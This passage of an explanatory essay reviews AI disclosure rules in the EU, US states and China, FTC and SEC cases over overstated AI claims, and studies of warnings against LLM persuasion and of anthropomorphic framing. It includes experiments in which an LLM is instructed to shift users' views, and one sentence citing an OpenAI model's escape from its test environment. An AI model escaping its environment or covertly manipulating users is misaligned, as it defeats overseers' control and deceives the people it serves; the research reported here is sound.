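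Article 50 addresses a simpler mistake, taking a machine for a person. Providers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Some providers had until 2 December to meet a related duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says this postponement did not cover systems that interact directly with people. The rule about automation bias in recruitment software, by contrast, will not apply for another year.

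Several US states have disclosure laws too. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which offer users something like a social relationship. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. New York requires regular reminders for adults as well.

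In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft called for a pop-up reminding users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and for extra reminders that they are talking to an AI if they show signs of dependence. Repeated reminders make sense only if people can know that a chatbot is a machine and still respond to it as they would to a person, as Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary famously did with his program ELIZA.

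US agencies have also acted against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a robot lawyer. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The same year, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The agencies brought these cases under general laws against deception, which apply to the seller's claims, so they did not have to show that fluent answers had fooled anyone.

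### Do disclosure and warnings work?

Disclosure alone is unlikely to help people judge a chatbot's answers. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Spatharioti and colleagues, wrong answers misled some participants even though they knew they were dealing with AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more informative warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants answered the same questions about a political topic before and after talking to an LLM instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that LLMs can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate.

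The warning reduced the shift in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 60%), or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the LLM would argue for made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. In both this study and *Safety Nudges*, people treated particular answers with more caution without turning against chatbots in general.

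This success does not show that warnings help people judge when to trust an LLM, because the LLM was trying to persuade people in every conversation and resisting it was never clearly a mistake. If the same warning also made people resist an accurate chatbot that was correcting a false belief, it would be lowering their confidence in everything chatbots say. Orchinik and Rand call for research on whether warnings can make people more discerning and not just more sceptical. Their participants also read the warning immediately before a single conversation, and a notice that appears every day may have less effect once people stop reading it.

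The warning also combined two messages, that an LLM's confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy and that someone may have given the LLM a hidden purpose. Either could have produced the effect. An experiment with only the first message would be a much better test of whether the public can learn to discount fluency.

### Do fluent machines inflate fears and company claims?

Critics of AI hype argue that human-like machines, and human-like descriptions of them, make AI seem more capable than it is. They say this helps companies sell weak products and leads politicians to focus on far-fetched dangers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, point out that critics of anthropomorphic language often assume it changes people's views without testing whether it does.

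One experiment tested the effect of describing AI in human-like language on 815 US adults, most of whom read articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems, which suggest things to watch or buy. The human-like version of one article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred only to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about matters such as loss of human control, AI replacing workers and AI's effect on society. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like language on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

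A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The first change is more convincing because they answered the same question about society both times. The questions about safety testing differed before and after, and no comparison group answered them without reading about AI, so some of that change may come from the different questions. Still, the experiment suggests that a text's content about AI matters more than whether it makes AI sound human. It did not test the effects of months of exposure or of talking to a chatbot.

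Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested another version of the charge, that stories about distant catastrophe distract people from present harms. In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading dramatic warnings did not reduce participants' concern about current problems.

The charge is stronger against companies. In one documented case, DoNotPay sold a capability it had not shown it had, and a service that writes like a lawyer is easier to sell as a lawyer. But fear of AI's power no longer depends on how well it talks, because campaigners can point to incidents such as the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment.

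### Has dismissing AI as talk delayed rules?

The opposite charge is that people who called LLMs mere parrots or autocomplete encouraged politicians to wait. This is partly plausible, since the public and most experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, and a legislator who expected little from AI in 2023 had less reason to prepare for the systems of 2026.

To show that the dismissive view delayed legislation, someone would need evidence that lawmakers held it and would have acted sooner without it. Voting records alone can't show this, and no survey or experiment described here tests it. Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Such debates are a good place to look for this evidence because legislators have to give reasons for their votes, but the study examines how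 the issue becomes partisan.

The main arguments against regulation now assume that AI is highly capable. According to the AI Policy Institute's summary, sceptics of regulation say that AI is speeding up drug discovery, widening access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses compete, and that early rules would sacrifice these gains and help China. They would not worry about losing these gains if they thought AI was only good at talking. Supporters of postponing the EU's rules likewise emphasised unfinished technical standards and the burden on companies rather than doubts about what AI can do.

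People with a low opinion of AI can still support regulating it. A legislator who thinks chatbots produce only plausible text, for example, could want rules for their use in court, where lawyers have already filed thousands of documents containing invented material.
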